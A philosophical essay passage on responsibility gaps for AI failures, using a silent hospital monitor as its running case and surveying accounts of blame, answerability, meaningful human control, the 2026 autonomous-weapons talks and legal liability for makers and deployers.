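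Public accountability is the duty of officials and public bodies to explain themselves to citizens. It can fail when a public body buys software from a private company that won't disclose how the software works, or when so many agencies exchange data that a citizen can't find out who introduced an error. If the hospital is public and the maker treats the model as a trade secret, the family may face this gap too.

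The active responsibility gap concerns the time before any harm occurs. People who design and use AI have a duty to prevent it from harming others, but they may not realise this, or may be unable or unmotivated to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their bad effects is not her job. They also describe soldiers who know the law but cannot use a new weapon lawfully because they lack training or the strength to resist their superiors.

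This gap matters most for failures to act, because a machine's omission can result from a human one. It could occur in any variant of the ward case. The engineers might think patient safety is the hospital's job, while the hospital's managers assume the engineers have dealt with it, so nobody asks which patients the model handles badly. If these people should have known better, they are to blame, and there is no culpability gap after the harm. If their ignorance was excusable, perhaps because nothing in their training or contracts suggested the duty was theirs, there may be no one to blame either.

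Da Silva objects to putting all four problems under one name because they have different causes, and solving one can leave the others unsolved. A law requiring explainable AI, for example, might help citizens understand a decision while leaving no one to blame for it. He would reserve the term for a mismatch between how much responsibility people can justly bear and how much it seems someone should bear. His objection to the label is fair. But an investigator who looks only for someone to blame could miss the engineers and managers who each left safety to the other, at least where their ignorance was excusable, even though their habits most need to change.

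### Replies that find someone responsible

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon divide philosophers' proposed solutions into three kinds. Some philosophers argue that people do meet the usual conditions for responsibility after all. Others would change the conditions. A third group accepts that no one is responsible and classes the harm as an accident.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter by Lauwaert and Oimann, denies that autonomous AI necessarily leads to a responsibility gap. This challenges Matthias's inference that makers and users are not responsible because the machines are unpredictable. Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish cases where no one is responsible from cases where we don't know who is. If you step in chewing gum on the pavement, someone is responsible for dropping it, but you will never find them. They also say that several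 people were responsible for the ferry disaster of 1987, and that the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what.

Many descriptions of responsibility gaps blur this distinction. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, describes several groups who can each plausibly pass responsibility on. The designers built only an early framework, the testers found that the system met every requirement, the implementers followed the protocol, and the operators can say that the system acted on its own. Longo concludes that no single one of them can rightfully be blamed. That might be true, or several people might deserve some blame in an organisation too complicated for anyone to tell. In the ward case we can stipulate that nobody could have foreseen the pattern, but a real investigator can only report that she found no one who should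 have foreseen it, which is much weaker evidence of a gap.

Lauwaert and Oimann also argue that because developers often cannot know exactly what an autonomous system will decide, they must think even more carefully than other designers about what could go wrong. A maker whose excuse is "we could not have foreseen this pattern" therefore still has to show how hard it looked for patterns it had not foreseen.

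A defender of the responsibility gap can accept all of this. If the maker looked as hard as anyone could reasonably ask and the model still missed the patient, the maker fulfilled its duty and the harm happened anyway. Matthias needs only some such cases, and there can be some even if autonomous AI does not *necessarily* produce a gap. The disagreement is then mostly about how often they occur.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, makes the stronger claim that technology creates no such gap. Da Silva summarises him as arguing that other practices of responsibility, such as asking people for their reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps in blame. On this view, someone can be responsible for a harm even if nobody deserves blame for it. Da Silva replies that one kind of responsibility can be present without another, so having someone to explain a harm does not guarantee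 that there is someone to blame. That seems right for the ward's learned model. The engineers can explain how they chose the recordings, and the family may accept the whole explanation and still find no one at fault.

### Kiener on too much responsibility

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener (2024) argues that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that the driver is answerable to the parents, though he is not to blame. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm if he caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

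This is close to Duff's view that people must answer even for innocent accidents. Kiener supports it with Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to do what it required. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today but couldn't should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver cannot undo the death, so his next best response includes acknowledging his part in it and explaining himself to the parents.

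Kiener then applies the account to an automated vehicle. Carol designs software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused. Kiener holds that both must answer for the whole crash, and so must any testers, regulators and managers who contributed to it. A person's duty to answer may be weaker when many others contributed, but it doesn't disappear.

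Kiener rejects Matthias's first step, at least for answerability, which he does not think requires control or foresight. He admits that this creates a problem, because nobody has the time to call everyone to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener's account is harder to apply to omissions, because it requires people to have contributed causally to the harm and he sets aside the difficulties that omissions raise. If a missing page can be a cause, as McGrath believes, the account applies to the ward case much as it does to the road case. If a second alarm had also stayed silent, its maker would have to answer too, because a page from either device would have been enough. If absences cannot be causes, Kiener would have to drop the causal requirement. He notes that dropping it may lead to even more responsibility, because anyone who had a relevant obligation can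 then be included. On the ward, that might include the regulator that approved the monitor and the managers who decided how many nurses to employ.

Defenders of a responsibility gap have two replies. Some philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the lorry driver is answerable for the death, because it does not reflect any judgement of his. The other reply accepts that he is answerable but holds that his answer may contain very little. Kiener says it can be enough for the driver to explain that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Even if a dozen engineers gave the patient's family the same explanation, the family would still have no one to blame.

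Kiener thinks that if there is a fair system for making people answer for a failure, it is unclear what blame would add unless their answers reveal a fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that if people can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to make systems safe, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and people may direct their anger at a scapegoat. The point about incentives is persuasive for a whole industry, where people could easily get into the habit of saying "nobody could have known". It is weaker for a single case in which everyone really did take care, because blaming them would not show them anything they should have done differently.

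### Whether a gap would matter

One can also accept Matthias's conclusion without being troubled by it. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars, with a twenty-minute signal delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. No one is responsible, and society bears the loss. If that is tolerable, someone who thinks responsibility gaps are a serious problem has to explain why the lift or monitor case is worse.

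Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and we accept this. Simpson and Müller would accept the same from AI if it reduces the overall risk, keeps the risk to each individual as small as possible, and fails as rarely as the technology allows. They therefore reject Sparrow's demand that someone always be able to bear responsibility for the deaths a weapon typically causes. The condition about individual risk matters on a hospital ward because a monitor might save more patients overall than human watchers would, but do worse for patients who were rare in its training recordings, and those patients could reasonably object.

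Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. People often face choices in which every option wrongs someone. They can deceive themselves about this, pass the choice to someone else, or make it and carry the burden. Passing the choice to a machine has fewer drawbacks, but only if we accept that afterwards nobody is responsible in the usual way. This argument is most plausible for systems such as software that allocates the last intensive care bed. It fits the ward monitor badly, because the hospital gave the monitor a long and tedious watch, and hardly anyone would be relieved that nobody is responsible for a patient it missed. Kiener also counts Peter Königs among those who argue that gaps are not a problem, and agrees that few writers explain why they would be.

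Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and acceptable, but they object that Simpson and Müller's comparison with bridges assumes what it needs to show. Engineers can say what reasonable care in building a bridge involves, but it is still disputed whether anyone can do so for a system whose behaviour depends on its data, its users and several companies. Until someone has set such a standard for learned monitors, a hospital that calls a missed patient an acceptable accident is judging its care by a standard it set itself. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would rather keep culpability gaps rare by designing systems for meaningful human control, so that what a system does stays tied to the reasons and abilities of particular people.

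## The view that a person must keep control, and answers for it

Advocates of meaningful human control argue that people should use a machine only if they control it well enough to remain responsible for what it does. On this view, the hospital should not have relied on a monitor overnight without making sure that someone could answer for it if it failed to raise an alarm.

### From the fire button to the ward

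The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a British campaign organisation, brought it to prominence in a series of papers beginning in 2013, as Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues recount in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (2024). The organisation wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" mattered because someone can press a fire button whenever a computer prompts her to, without knowing what she is attacking.

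Many governments preferred a requirement for meaningful human control to a ban on autonomous weapons. Abbink and colleagues think the requirement appealed to them partly because it allowed weapons some autonomy as long as people could control them, and partly because diplomats could discuss control without first agreeing on what "autonomy" means. But nobody had settled what made control meaningful, so engineers and lawmakers had little to work from.

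Having a person approve each attack is an obvious safeguard for a weapon, but it doesn't help when a machine fails to act. When the monitor on the ward stays silent, the nurse has no decision to approve or overrule. People would need another way to control a machine's omissions.

### Guidance control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives an account of control that covers omissions as well as actions. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes in the brain or in upbringing. On their theory, a responsible person needs "guidance control", which has two parts.

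The process that leads to her action must respond to reasons. It need not respond to every reason, but in a broad enough range of circumstances she must be able to recognise a strong reason to do something, or not to do it, and act accordingly. In one example, a person who lacks this ability fails to act. An agoraphobic sees someone in the street whom he could rescue without serious risk. He knows he ought to help, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult for him to go outside.

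The process must also be the person's own, which rules out brainwashing and subliminal persuasion. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her because of them. If she settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it and knew it was random.

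Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to machines that people act through. If a hospital watches its patients with a monitor, the monitor is part of the process that determines when a nurse comes, and both conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people and equipment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the adapted conditions tracking and tracing, and consider both necessary for meaningful human control.

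### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The term comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which says that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it if it were false. A thermometer tracks the temperature in this sense, but a clock that stopped at noon does not track the time even at noon, because it would show noon at any hour.

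A system can therefore give the right answers and still fail the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies in photographs. It did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The same thing can happen with silence. Most patients are stable for most of the night, so a monitor with a dead sensor can go for hours being silent only when it should be. It fails the tracking condition that whole time, long before anyone comes to harm. But a single missed page does not prove that a monitor fails the condition, because no system responds perfectly. Someone has to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for the system's purpose, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would set it higher in healthcare than in a shop. A component that stays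 silent when there is a reason to act fails tracking if it would also have stayed silent in too many similar cases.

### Tracing

A system meets the tracing condition if at least one of its designers or users is in a position to understand what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects.

Philosophers already used tracing for cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink. Van den Hoven applies this to pilots who rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before relying on it, a pilot ought to check that it will let him do what he may have to do, or have someone check for him. If he does neither and later can't avoid a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missing check. If the designers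 made such a check impossible, the responsibility may trace back to them.

The same person must understand both what the system can do and that they are responsible for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly what a weapon cannot do but don't feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to take that responsibility. The commanders accept it, but they overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that there is arguably a responsibility gap in this case, but they think designers, trainers and institutions should prevent such gaps before anyone uses the system.

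### Three silent monitors

In the threshold variant of the ward case, the monitor tracked the facts, since its readings were correct. It did not track the reasons, because a fall in oxygen smaller than the threshold was already a good reason to page the nurse. The tracing condition was probably met, because an engineer at the manufacturer chose the threshold, could work out what would happen to a patient whose oxygen fell by slightly less, and knew that choosing it was her job.

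In the sensor variant, the monitor responded properly to reasons, since it would have paged the nurse if it had received a true reading, but it failed to track the facts. Whether the tracing condition held depends on how the hospital arranged maintenance. If a technician knew that sensors wear out and that replacing them was her job, the silence traces back to her, or to a manager who gave her no time to do it. But the maker's staff might have known about the wear and thought maintenance was the hospital's job, while the hospital's staff accepted responsibility for the equipment but did not know that the sensors wore out. In that case, the two groups were in the same position as the programmers and the commanders.

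In the learned-model variant, the monitor failed to track the danger to this patient, but whether it failed the tracking condition overall depends on how many such patients there are. The tracing condition is harder to assess because it does not specify how much a person must understand. The maker's engineers presumably knew that a model trained on recordings will miss some patterns absent from them. The tracing condition was met if that knowledge is enough, but not if someone had to be able to tell which patients the model would miss, since nobody could.

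The condition mentions the system's capabilities and possible effects, which suggests that general knowledge is enough to meet it. If so, meeting the condition doesn't settle whether a person is responsible, because Matthias and his critics disagree about whether general foresight is enough for responsibility.

The nurse was on the ward in all three variants, but her presence did not give her control over the watch, because she could not respond to a fall in oxygen that she had no way of noticing. For this reason, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that having a human "in the loop" is not sufficient for control.

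### Whose reasons, and which ones

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to *human* reasons, but these may be the reasons of a designer or a legislator rather than the user. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes a "proximity scale" that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later developed for automated driving. It sorts reasons by how close they are to the system's behaviour, from the driver's immediate reasons to the values of society. On the ward, the nurse's need to know about one patient tonight is close to the monitor's behaviour, and the hospital's policy on false alarms is further away. The two conflict whenever the alarm threshold is a compromise between them.

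The word "reason" is also ambiguous. A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. People often have one without the other. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. A monitor that learned to withhold the pages that tired night staff dismiss would track their motivating reasons very well. But the patient's falling oxygen is a normative reason to page the nurse, however tired she is.

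The condition makes more sense if it concerns normative reasons. Fischer and Ravizza developed their theory to explain why, for example, a drug addict may not be responsible for taking a drug. The addict has plenty of motivation to take it but lacks the ability to act on his good reasons to stop.

This reading makes it harder to use tracking to identify who is responsible. Some writers on meaningful human control hold that the people whose reasons a machine tracks are the people in control of it. But the patient's danger is a reason for the nurse, the hospital and the maker alike, so it does not single out any of them. For a utilitarian, all moral reasons are like this. The most plausible solution is for an investigator to use tracking to judge the machine and tracing to find the person responsible.

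Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, turned the two conditions into four properties that designers can aim for:

- The system has an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate.
- The people and the AI agents have appropriate and compatible representations of the system and its surroundings.
- The responsibility a person bears is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.
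- Explicit links connect what the AI agents do with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The ward's sensor variant violates the second property, because the nurse took the decayed sensor's silence to mean that the patient was healthy. The first property would have helped with the learned model. If the maker had written down which kinds of patient the recordings covered, the hospital could have had a person watch patients of other kinds, though this would not have protected a patient who seemed ordinary until that night.

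Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, go further and deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some harms are blameless, and that blame for the rest falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think we should worry instead about a "control gap", which exists when a machine's control over what happens falls short of the guidance control it ought to imitate, so that it imposes more risk than is morally acceptable. This idea is useful for failures to act because someone can look for a control gap before a patient is harmed. The maker or the hospital could measure how often the learned model misses dangerous falls and compare that with an acceptable rate. They would still need to agree on that rate, and the dispute over whether AI is like a bridge shows how hard that is.

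### Putting the account into practice

Calvert reviews attempts to apply meaningful human control in defence, driving and healthcare. In defence, Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish three policies. A person can confine a weapon to set limits ("boxed autonomy"), keep control of every critical event ("denied autonomy"), or watch the weapon constantly and step in when necessary ("supervised autonomy"). They also propose if-then rules for what human control a weapon needs, given its mission, location and way of performing its task.

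Some of these policies suit failures to act better than others. A hospital can box a monitor in by using it only for patients like those in its training recordings, but it can't easily deny the monitor the power to stay silent. And if someone supervised the monitor constantly by checking its patients, the hospital would hardly need the monitor.

Researchers on automated driving have scored the tracing condition by identifying the people involved with a vehicle and estimating how much meaningful control each can exert over it. This improves on Kwik's framework for weapons, which Calvert criticises for including only the operator.

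Healthcare has no explicit framework yet. Calvert explains this by saying that a support system always has a clear human controller. That is obviously true of a surgical robot that copies the movements of a surgeon's hands, but much less clear for a ward monitor. The nurse is in charge of responding to pages, but nobody is in charge of watching the patients while she believes the monitor is doing it. Healthcare may need an explicit framework sooner than Calvert's explanation suggests.

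### Accepting responsibility in advance

Even the best-designed system will sometimes do something its designers did not expect. The coin toss suggests a simple approach in which whoever decides to rely on a machine accepts responsibility for the results, including the ones she can't predict.

Deane Baker's book *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* defends this idea with an analogy to dogs. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?*, part of a training tool for British defence projects, uses the analogy to explain who answers for autonomous weapons. If a military dog "goes rogue" and hurts someone, its owner or handler is accountable, and nobody thinks the dog's independence leaves a gap. The army may have the dog killed, but for public safety rather than as punishment.

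The training tool extends the analogy to someone who looks after a new neighbour's dog. She answers for what the dog does in her care, even if she knows little about it. A neighbour who forgot to mention that it hates postmen shares the responsibility. Similarly, the hospital would answer for its monitor, and the maker would share the responsibility if it had kept quiet about patients the model handled badly.

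I find the analogy most convincing as a claim about answering and paying.

It is weaker as a claim about blame, since a handler who trained and restrained a dog properly may not be to blame when it bites. It also needs an extra step to cover failures to act. An owner answers for a bite because she brought a potentially dangerous animal among people. If her guard dog sleeps through a burglary next door, she owes the neighbours nothing unless she had committed to guarding their house. The hospital made that kind of commitment when it took on the patient's care.

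Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, even if nothing except that agreement connects her to its actions. They call this "blank check" responsibility. They are replying directly to Sparrow, who thought that nobody could justly bear that responsibility.

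In a 2022 paper, Kiener accepts only part of the proposal. He denies that a commander can make herself liable to blame and punishment in this way. But he thinks people can make themselves *answerable* for harm that an AI system causes simply by declaring that they are, even after the harm has occurred, much as they can permit something by consenting to it. His version seems better. If the hospital's medical director promises to answer for the monitor, the patient's family gains a right to an explanation from her, but the promise doesn't make her conduct careless if it was careful.

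### The scapegoat objection

An organisation could abuse this view by appointing someone to take the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible without the relevant kind of control may be "morally unfair" and hard for courts to enforce. They also say that the purpose of tracing goes well beyond finding a culprit, because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent the harm.

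Their formal definition of tracing is weaker than that, however, because it covers only what a person is in a position to understand. Suppose a junior engineer at the maker warned that the recordings were not varied enough, and her managers overruled her. She understood the model and knew that people might hold her responsible for it, so she satisfies the definition, but blaming her would be absurd. The third property on Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' list deals with this problem by tying responsibility to ability and authority.

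By that standard, the night nurse is the wrong person to accept responsibility for the monitor. She did not choose it, has not seen its test results and cannot put more staff on the ward. If the hospital made her sign a statement accepting responsibility, that would be evidence only that she needed the job. The medical director, by contrast, can demand the test results, restrict the monitor to certain patients, order regular checks or send it back to the maker.

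Even someone with authority may face an impossible task. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, who lists what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the chance that the enemy could tamper with it, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. An official procedure can require her to assess all of this even if she is unable to. Likewise, an organisation should not assume that supervisors can step in when a machine fails unless it has evidence that they can.

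Having to face the family would not make the director a scapegoat if she had the authority and the information, and the learned model still missed a pattern nobody could have foreseen. This holds only if nobody treats her willingness to answer as an admission of fault.

### The weapons talks of 2026

Governments have discussed human control of weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In September 2026 an expert group finished a report meant to prepare for rules. The United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Tan (2026), in a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, adds that a requirement for such systems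 to operate predictably and reliably was deleted too. Calvert counts both qualities among the most basic requirements of meaningful human control, on which he thought the debate had reached consensus. Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

Support for negotiations was broad. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The CCW committee chair, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, had proposed a draft protocol by 2028, and the member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide on his proposal.

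At the conference, states disagreed about whether the existing laws of war were enough. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia argued that they already govern autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not written for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states led the push for a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

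Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire. Such a ban implies a narrower idea of control than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's, which allows that a commander who is far from an attack and does not individually approve it could still control it if the weapon met both conditions. They doubted that the weapons and commanders of 2018 met them.

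The talks ran into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to a treaty, reports that at about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

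The states gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate. The states did not decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and they left its content, including any requirement of human control, to be settled during drafting. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block any proposal.

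## The view that makers and deployers answer

Before the hospital bought its monitor, it might have paid someone to sit up with the patients most at risk. If that watcher had fallen asleep, the family of a harmed patient would have blamed the hospital too, because the hospital had taken on the patient's care. On the view that makers and deployers answer, the hospital's position is no better now that a machine has the job. The argument goes like this:

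1. The hospital owed its patients a reasonable watch at night.
2. It chose to provide that watch with a machine, which cannot owe the patients anything itself.
3. Choosing a different way to perform a duty does not cancel the duty.
4. So the hospital still owes the watch, and must answer if the machine fails to keep it.

People who think a component can have obligations of its own would dispute the second step. The third is hard to deny.

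The maker's duty needs a separate argument, because the maker owed this patient nothing before it built the monitor. It acquired a duty by designing the monitor's role, including when it would page and when it would stay silent, and by selling the device to people it knew would rely on it. Profit strengthens the case, because the maker earns money from each monitor and the hospital saves on wages, so it seems unfair to leave the patient with the losses. But the duty does not depend on profit, since a charity that gave monitors away would still have to choose the paging threshold carefully.

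Even a good human watcher misses things. If the hospital had a duty only to keep a reasonable watch, the argument does not explain why it should answer for a failure that reasonable care would not have prevented. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed three grounds for holding an organisation responsible for a machine's failure, and they differ mainly on this point.

### Negligence

The least controversial way to hold the maker or the hospital responsible is to show that it was careless. Porter and colleagues list the usual conditions for negligence in common-law countries: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm was of a kind the duty covered. In the ward case, a maker that never tested its threshold would probably meet these conditions, and so would a hospital that let its sensors decay.

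A deployer can also be careless in ways that don't arise with a human watcher. The hospital might use the monitor on children when the maker tested it only on adults, or cancel the nurses' regular rounds before finding out how often the monitor misses a fall in oxygen. In each case, the fault lies in a decision that someone at the hospital made weeks or months before the monitor failed to sound an alarm.

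This route does not hold the maker or the hospital responsible when both were careful and the learned model missed a pattern no one could have foreseen. It can also fail when someone was careless, because the family would need the maker's test records to prove it.

### The model of the employer

An employer is often liable for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer hired, trained and supervised the employee well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The usual reasons are that the employer created the job, benefits from it, and can insure against its risks more easily than a victim can.

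If a human watcher falls asleep, the patient's family has to prove only that the watcher was careless, but if a monitor fails to sound an alarm, they have to prove that the hospital itself was at fault or that the product was defective. A hospital could therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with machines, even if patients were no safer. This is a strong reason to extend employers' liability for their staff to cover their machines.

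Vicarious liability does not easily cover machines, because it makes one party liable for another's wrong, and a machine, which is not a legal person, cannot commit one. An expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed a way around this in its 2019 report on liability for AI. An organisation that used a machine as it would use a human assistant would be liable for the machine as it would be for the assistant. Courts would measure the machine's performance against a human's until machines became better than people, and after that against comparable machines. On the ward, the hospital would have to pay if an attentive watcher would have noticed the patient's decline, but not otherwise, at least while human watchers remained the standard.

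English law has a related doctrine, the non-delegable duty. In *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson. She alleged that the teacher and the lifeguard, who did not work for the school authority, had been slow to notice she was in trouble. The Supreme Court held that the authority could have others perform its duty of care but would still be liable if they performed it negligently. The court's conditions for such a duty cover hospital patients as well as schoolchildren, but they require negligence by whoever took on the task. A court would therefore have to stretch the doctrine to cover an automated monitor.

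### Moral entanglement

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that the people who made an autonomous system ought to take responsibility for the harm it causes, even if they are not at fault. Goetze accepts that often nobody is clearly to blame for such harm, partly for Matthias's reasons and partly because so many people stand between the programmer and the outcome.

If a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, we expect the parents to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, even though they didn't do it. If they only scolded the child, as someone at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

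Goetze explains such cases by moral entanglement, which exists when it is unclear how far a person's own agency is involved in what someone or something else does. The parents have shaped their child, but the child also acts independently, and the two influences can't be clearly separated. An entangled person has reason to take on some of the duties of a guilty person, such as apologising, compensating the victim, explaining what happened and preventing it from happening again. These are obligations if the entanglement is strong, but other considerations can outweigh them if it is weak.

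Goetze argues that computing professionals are entangled with their systems in two ways. First, they build their intentions into how a system responds to its inputs. This is true even of a system that learns, because they choose the training data and decide when training is complete. Second, their profession is part of who they are, and it often puts them in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. Goetze includes people who deploy a system as well as those who design it.

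This account fits failures to act quite well. By choosing when the monitor would page, the engineers also chose when it would stay silent. They did not know about this patient's pattern, but the silence still resulted from their choices.

Goetze does not think strict liability solves the moral problem. It determines who pays, but not how we should judge that person or whether we should expect an apology. Goetze also thinks professional codes alone are not enough, because computing associations rarely censure a member and a programmer who loses membership can keep working.

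Goetze's measure of an entanglement's strength is odd, though, because it depends on how important the connection is to a person's identity. This suggests that an engineer who sees the job as a way to pay the rent owes the patient less than a devoted colleague does. That difference is irrelevant to the patient. Goetze could answer that every computing professional has the same professional duty, but then the responsibility comes mostly from that duty rather than from the entanglement. Another problem is that individual engineers, though they can apologise and explain, usually cannot recall a product or pay for a lifetime of care. The view is more practical if the company that employs them has to take responsibility too.

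### The ship that did not turn

A real failure may involve half a dozen makers and deployers. Porter and colleagues propose a diagram for sorting out who is responsible for what, and demonstrate it on an invented accident at sea.

A remote operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that it will hit a crewed vessel unless it changes course. Before the operator can act, the connection fails, and the ship switches to autonomous operation. Heavy rain and a layer of salt have degraded its camera images. Its collision-avoidance system cannot classify the other vessel in time, so the ship does not turn. The crew of the other vessel expect the ship to follow the international collision rules. By the time they realise it won't, they cannot get out of the way, and several of them die.

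Porter and colleagues begin by drawing arrows from every person, organisation and event that helped to cause the collision. They then add the tasks and duties that each party had, the parties who might be legally liable, and finally those who might be morally responsible. The AI system appears in the diagram as a cause with a task, but no line of liability or moral responsibility can end at it. This directs attention to the people and organisations around it:

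| Party | Possible failure | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Communications provider | Not keeping the ship connected | Did it maintain the service and supply suitable hardware? |
| Remote operator | Not steering away, not warning the other crew | Was there another way to raise the alarm? |
| Ship's owner | Not looking after the cameras | Did it arrange proper inspection and maintenance? |
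| Sensor manufacturer | Not allowing for salt | Did it consider conditions at sea? |
| Ship's manufacturer | Approving a system that could not classify every obstacle | Could it have foreseen how serious this weakness was? |
| AI developer | Not preparing the system for bad images | Did it allow for foreseeable conditions? |

The separate passes are useful because they can clear a person of one failure without clearing her of another. The operator is not morally responsible for failing to steer the ship, since she had no connection to it, but she may be responsible for failing to warn the other crew if she could have done so. Without such distinctions, the nearest human can become what Porter and colleagues call a "liability sink", who bears the liability because she is the easiest person to sue. They cite the fatal Uber test-car crash in Tempe in 2018, for which only the safety driver bore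 criminal liability.

The diagram is less useful for weighing one party's responsibility against another's. Porter and colleagues note that a claimant might sue over the dirty cameras because tracing the AI system's failure to a particular company would be much harder. A court could then make the owner pay for poor cleaning without examining a worse mistake in the software. Porter and colleagues also say that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it can "simply evaporate". Matthias thinks it sometimes does, and a diagram of who might be responsible cannot disprove that.

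### What makers and deployers can say in reply

A maker may be right to answer blame by pointing to the problem of many hands and saying that its own contribution was small, but this is a poor reason to leave the victim unpaid. The law can let the victim claim full compensation from one company, which can then recover shares from the others. The companies are better placed than the victim to work out who did what.

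A more serious reply is that nobody could have foreseen the harm. If that is true, nobody deserves blame. Supporters of strict liability answer that the maker, unlike a patient, can estimate how many emergencies its monitor will miss, even if it can't predict which ones, and include the cost in the price.

Strict liability can be unfair to companies whose products prevent harm. Suppose a new monitor saves nine in ten patients who would otherwise have died unnoticed. If its maker has to pay for every tenth patient, it is worse off than a company that never built a monitor and saved no one. The strength of this objection depends on what the monitor replaced. If the ward previously had no night watch, strict liability would penalize an improvement. If the hospital dismissed a human watcher, patients lost that person's protection, and it is reasonable to ask the hospital to pay for harm that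 results from the change.

Makers and deployers can also try to pass the duty to the user through a contract or a manual. Matthias and Sparrow both accept that responsibility can pass to the user when the maker discloses what its machine cannot do. This is sometimes right, as when the maker tells the hospital not to use the monitor for newborn babies and the hospital does so anyway. Most of the fault is then the hospital's. A warning is a much weaker defence when the user can't act on it. A maker whose manual told nurses to "check patients continuously" would be asking them to do the job that the hospital bought the monitor to do. The maker and the hospital can agree by contract which of them will bear a loss, but the patient is not a party to that contract, and under a British statute of 1977 a business cannot exclude its liability for death or injury that its negligence causes.

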